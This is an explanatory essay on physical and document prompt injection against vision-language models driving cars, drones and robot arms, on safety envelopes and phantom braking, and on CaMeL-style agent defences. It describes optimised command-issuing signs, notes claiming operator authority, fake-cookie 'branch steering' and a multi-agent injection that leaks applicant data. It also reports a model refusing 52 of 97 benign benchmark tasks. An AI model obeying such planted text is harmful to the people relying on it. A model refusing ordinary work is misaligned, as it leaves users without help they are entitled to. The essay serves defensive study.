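Most vision-language models that drive are research projects. In DriveLM, for example, a model receives six camera images, answers a series of questions about what is ahead and what may happen next, and uses the answers to choose an action. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, which produces a planned path and a description in words. *Language2Drive* (2026) cites several driving models published in 2026, including Qwen-Drive-1.0, which its developers call "an initial step".

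In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues wrote that the need to react in real time still limited the use of these models in safety-critical control, and that cars used them more for supporting jobs, such as describing a scene. Manufacturers publish little about what the language model in a particular car can decide, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has changed.

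Speed matters less for a robot arm on a workbench, where the model often serves as a planner. It breaks a person's request into steps and leaves the movements to a separate controller.

### Signs that give orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed printed signs that make a vision-language model issue the command an attacker wants. They needed one sign to work from many viewpoints, so they searched for the design that succeeded on the most images:

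maximise over π the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ*

Here π is the wording and colours of the sign, g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, p is the developer's prompt, f is the model's answer, and yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, but has to know the prompt and be able to test signs on the model beforehand. In the experiments, a second language model proposed short phrases and adjusted them based on which had worked. A search program then tried the phrases in different colours.

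The researchers attacked three systems. A drone had to pick the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, DriveLM had to choose a driving action, and a drone-tracking program called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. Each ran on either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on images that had played no part in designing the signs:

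| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images with no sign present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 51.3% attack success rate. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, but it was easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it reads text better. If so, greater ability made the model more vulnerable, as it did with the encoded jailbreaks, which worked on GPT-4 because it could decode them.

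The wording mattered more than the colours, but the attack worked best when both were good. In the landing task, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.3% of the time with good colours but poor wording, 25.5% with good wording in plain colours, and 72.75% with both good wording and good colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also fooled DriveLM, and using these languages would make an attack harder for some passers-by to notice.

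In a flight simulator, the drone went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign and to the clear roof in every run without one. The researchers also put a small robotic car behind another one, so that the right command was to stop. GPT-4o produced the wrong command, to proceed, for 4.3% of photographs without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle in front, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These are error rates for individual photographs, not collision rates.

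GPT-4o's explanations in the robot test mentioned the vehicle in front and the danger of a collision, but the model still ordered the car forward because the sign indicated that this was safe. The model had perceived the scene correctly, so the sign affected only its decision.

Ling and colleagues tested signs made by a more restricted attacker, who doesn't know what the user will ask and can't experiment on the deployed system. The signs succeeded between 70% and 98% of the time in simulations with ten models, and more than 80% of the time with a camera on a ground vehicle.

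Other tests found lower rates. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed printed notes on a table where a model had to plan how a robot arm would sort fruit and vegetables. The notes changed the plan in the intended way in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers wrote the notes without an optimiser, which probably explains part of the difference from CHAI.

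Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user worded the task. Criminals who told Claude they were security testers were also claiming an authority the model couldn't check.

Nearly every successful attack left a trace, because the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues could therefore split the success rate into two parts:

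success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen's responses mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but the bigger difference was that they usually did not follow them.

Text in a scene can do other kinds of harm. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words that make a robot's model reason for too long, which could be dangerous when the robot has to react quickly. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the same weakness in smart glasses, where the text misleads the wearer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%.

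### Why a car has to read

These attacks are prompt injections, because a third party puts instructions into material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Developers of document assistants usually try to make the model treat everything in a document, including any instructions, as information rather than orders.

Samarakoon and colleagues applied the same idea to their robot. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Painting over all the text before the model received the image stopped the attack in all 5,400 trials. But the robot didn't need to read anything to do its job, and nobody tried to write a note that the text detector would miss.

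A driver has to obey written orders from strangers, such as a road worker's stop board or a hand-painted "road closed" sign after a flood. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars already have trouble with people who direct traffic using signs, and a car that ignored text would do worse. They also doubt that a car could check who wrote a sign. A smart speaker can accept orders only from one household, but there is no fixed list of people entitled to give directions on a public road.

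A car could treat orders to be careful differently from permission to go ahead. It could stop for any plausible stop sign, but never move towards an obstacle because of a sign. This rule would have defeated the attack on the robotic car. It would also let anyone with a cardboard stop sign halt traffic, although people can already immobilise a robotaxi with a traffic cone.

### A distance that the planner cannot overrule

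A rule against driving into obstacles works even if a sign has completely fooled the language model. Engineers call a set of such limits a safety envelope. Software outside the planner enforces the limits regardless of the planner's output.

The best-known envelope for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the three Mobileye researchers proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the same paper that argued for redundant sensors. It turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

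d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout that time, then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

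Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then:

d = 20 + 1.5 + 23²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 63 metres

When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the rear car won't hit the front car is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, which is by definition long enough for the required braking, and ends with the rear car stopped or at a safe distance again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of these rules, including the version for cars driving towards each other.

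The guarantee depends on the front car never braking harder than B. A cautious engineer could assume it might stop instantly, which removes the last term and raises the distance to about 88 metres. Few drivers leave such a gap in busy traffic, and other cars would keep moving into it. The Mobileye researchers therefore want regulators to set these values, since they determine how much risk a car may take.

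An envelope that measured distance with a separate sensor would have helped the robotic car in the CHAI test. It would not have helped CloudTrack, because a drone that follows the wrong car at a safe distance does not break any distance rule.

The envelope also depends on the accuracy of the positions it receives. If an attack on perception makes the car ahead appear 65 metres away when the real gap is 50 metres, the gap counts as safe under the rule, using the figures above. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as badly as the rule permits, the rear car will hit it at about 10 m/s. And if the sensors miss an object completely, as they missed the traffic cone designed to fool both camera and LiDAR, the envelope has no distance to check.

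### Braking for nothing

If an envelope isn't enough, a car can fall back to a safe state, such as a controlled stop at the side of the road, but it first has to detect that something is wrong. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns an alleged failure to do this in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars, NHTSA examined whether the software failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance, and so failed to warn the driver appropriately.

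A car that reacts too readily may brake when it has no reason to. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the case in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which counts about 25,900 reports to Tesla and the agency, excluding duplicates. Typically, a car with cruise control on lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road, with nothing in its lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road.

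Tesla's switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021 may have been the cause. Some of Tesla's data fit that explanation, but the report doesn't establish it. Tesla issued software updates in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

The agency found no crashes and judged the hazard to be low. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not leave their lanes or stop completely. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect. A driverless car that braked for shadows would have nobody to press the accelerator, so its maker could not rely on this record.

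There is a limit to how cautiously a car maker can have its cars respond to suspicious signs, because most of the stops would be false alarms, known as phantom braking.

### A plan that the data cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what a deceived language model can do. It protects agents, meaning models that use tools such as email and calendars, and it builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Monday's meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague:

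1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program. It has three steps: find the notes, summarise them, and email the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It sends the notes to a second, quarantined model for the summary. That model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels the summary with its origin. Before sending the email, it checks the label against a policy, such as a list of people who may read the notes.

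If the notes contain a hidden order to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but the program has no step that sends that email, and the quarantined model can't add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) expresses mathematically that an injection can't add a tool call when a trusted planner has fixed the plan.

The attacker can still change values inside the plan. Hidden text could make the summary false, or supply a stranger's address if the program takes the recipient from the notes. The policies in step 3 are meant to catch the wrong address, but they don't ensure that the summary is true.

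The main test for such agents is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in settings such as banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ten defences on five models, with injections that a program adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models, agents using it completed the fewest ordinary tasks. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every standard attack on one small model but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Rewording an injection doesn't help much against CaMeL, because CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising injections.

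In some of the same tests, the user asked an agent to do whatever was on a to-do list at a web address, so the agent had to take its instructions from an untrusted page. With no defence, attacks on one model succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with at most 63.9% for tasks where the user had named the action. A planner that can't see the list can't write the program in advance, and a car that has to follow a diversion sign has the same problem.

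One answer is to write a plan that covers every situation the agent might meet. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner wrote programs averaging about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the separation, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% when allowed five attempts.

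The researchers also found an attack that stays inside the plan, which they call branch steering. Nearly every plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertiser can put a fake cookie notice in an ad, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The program runs exactly as written but on false information about the screen, just as a car can correctly apply a following-distance rule to a wrong distance. Cross-checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped some of these attacks, but others got past even the strictest check by a second model.

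Branches in a plan also complicate the labels. If untrusted text decides which of two steps the program takes, the attacker has influenced the outcome even if none of that text reaches a tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that track only data are therefore not enough for every plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that CaMeL's use of Python, a flexible programming language, makes it difficult to check a plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can do this check.

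A group of protected agents can still be vulnerable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

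The fix was to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to forbid tool results in the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the new version. These rates are averages across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5, and never on GPT-5.5. The test used a fixed set of attacks, however, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model tested.

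The usefulness lost to CaMeL seems to shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. That is still a large loss for a commercial product, though it may be worth accepting for an agent that can move money.

### When the answer is the harm

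CaMeL depends on having a trusted source for its plan. In a prompt injection, the user is honest but a document may contain an attacker's instructions, so CaMeL takes its plan only from the user. This doesn't protect against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. CaMeL would turn the user's request into a program, and separating instructions from data would not reveal that the request was malicious.

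Limits on actions can still stop a jailbreaker who needs the model to act, for example if its tools block connections to a server without the owner's permission. They don't help if he wants instructions for making a nerve agent, because the answer itself is harmful. A car's perception error has to pass through a planner, a safety envelope and the brakes before anyone gets hurt, and engineers can intervene at each stage. With dangerous instructions, the last chance to intervene is a check on the output before the user reads it.

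The same gap exists for some prompt injections. When a recruiter asks for a score for each CV, hidden text in one of them can make the quarantined model inflate that candidate's score without causing any unexpected tool calls. CaMeL prevents the hidden text from triggering emails or the deletion of other CVs, but the recruiter still shouldn't trust the score.

### Refusal as a safe state

A refusal is the nearest thing a chatbot has to a controlled stop. In some ways it is better, because a model can stop mid-sentence without obstructing anyone, while a car needs time and space to stop and may then block a lane.

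The difficulty is deciding when to refuse. A following-distance rule applies whether or not anyone is attacking, but refusal usually depends on the model or a classifier recognising a dangerous request. A jailbreak succeeds by preventing that recognition, so the fallback tends to fail when it is needed.

Language models can also refuse harmless tasks, which is their equivalent of phantom braking. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, even though no attack was present. They suspect that the model recognised features of a well-known security benchmark, so the rate in normal use may be much lower. An attacker might also cause refusals by putting alarming text in a document that he wants an assistant to reject, much as someone could hold up a false stop sign.

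Tesla drivers could override a false alarm by pressing the accelerator, which did a lot to keep phantom braking harmless. A chatbot's developer can't safely give every user the same override, because jailbreakers would use it. Verified access is a partial substitute that gives the override only to people the developer has checked.

An agent can also ask before it acts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification during tests that expected immediate action, and suggests that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive steps may be an effective defence. This should help against prompt injection, because an honest user can notice an unexpected payment and reject it, unless the agent asks so often that they approve everything out of habit. It doesn't help against jailbreaking, because the user is the attacker and will confirm the step.

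An agent can also do damage by stopping partway through a task. If it cancels a customer's flight and then refuses to book the replacement, the customer is worse off than if it had refused at the start. A car that stops in a tunnel has a similar problem. Developers can reduce the risk by ordering the steps so that the agent can safely stop after any of them, for example by booking the new flight before canceling the old one.
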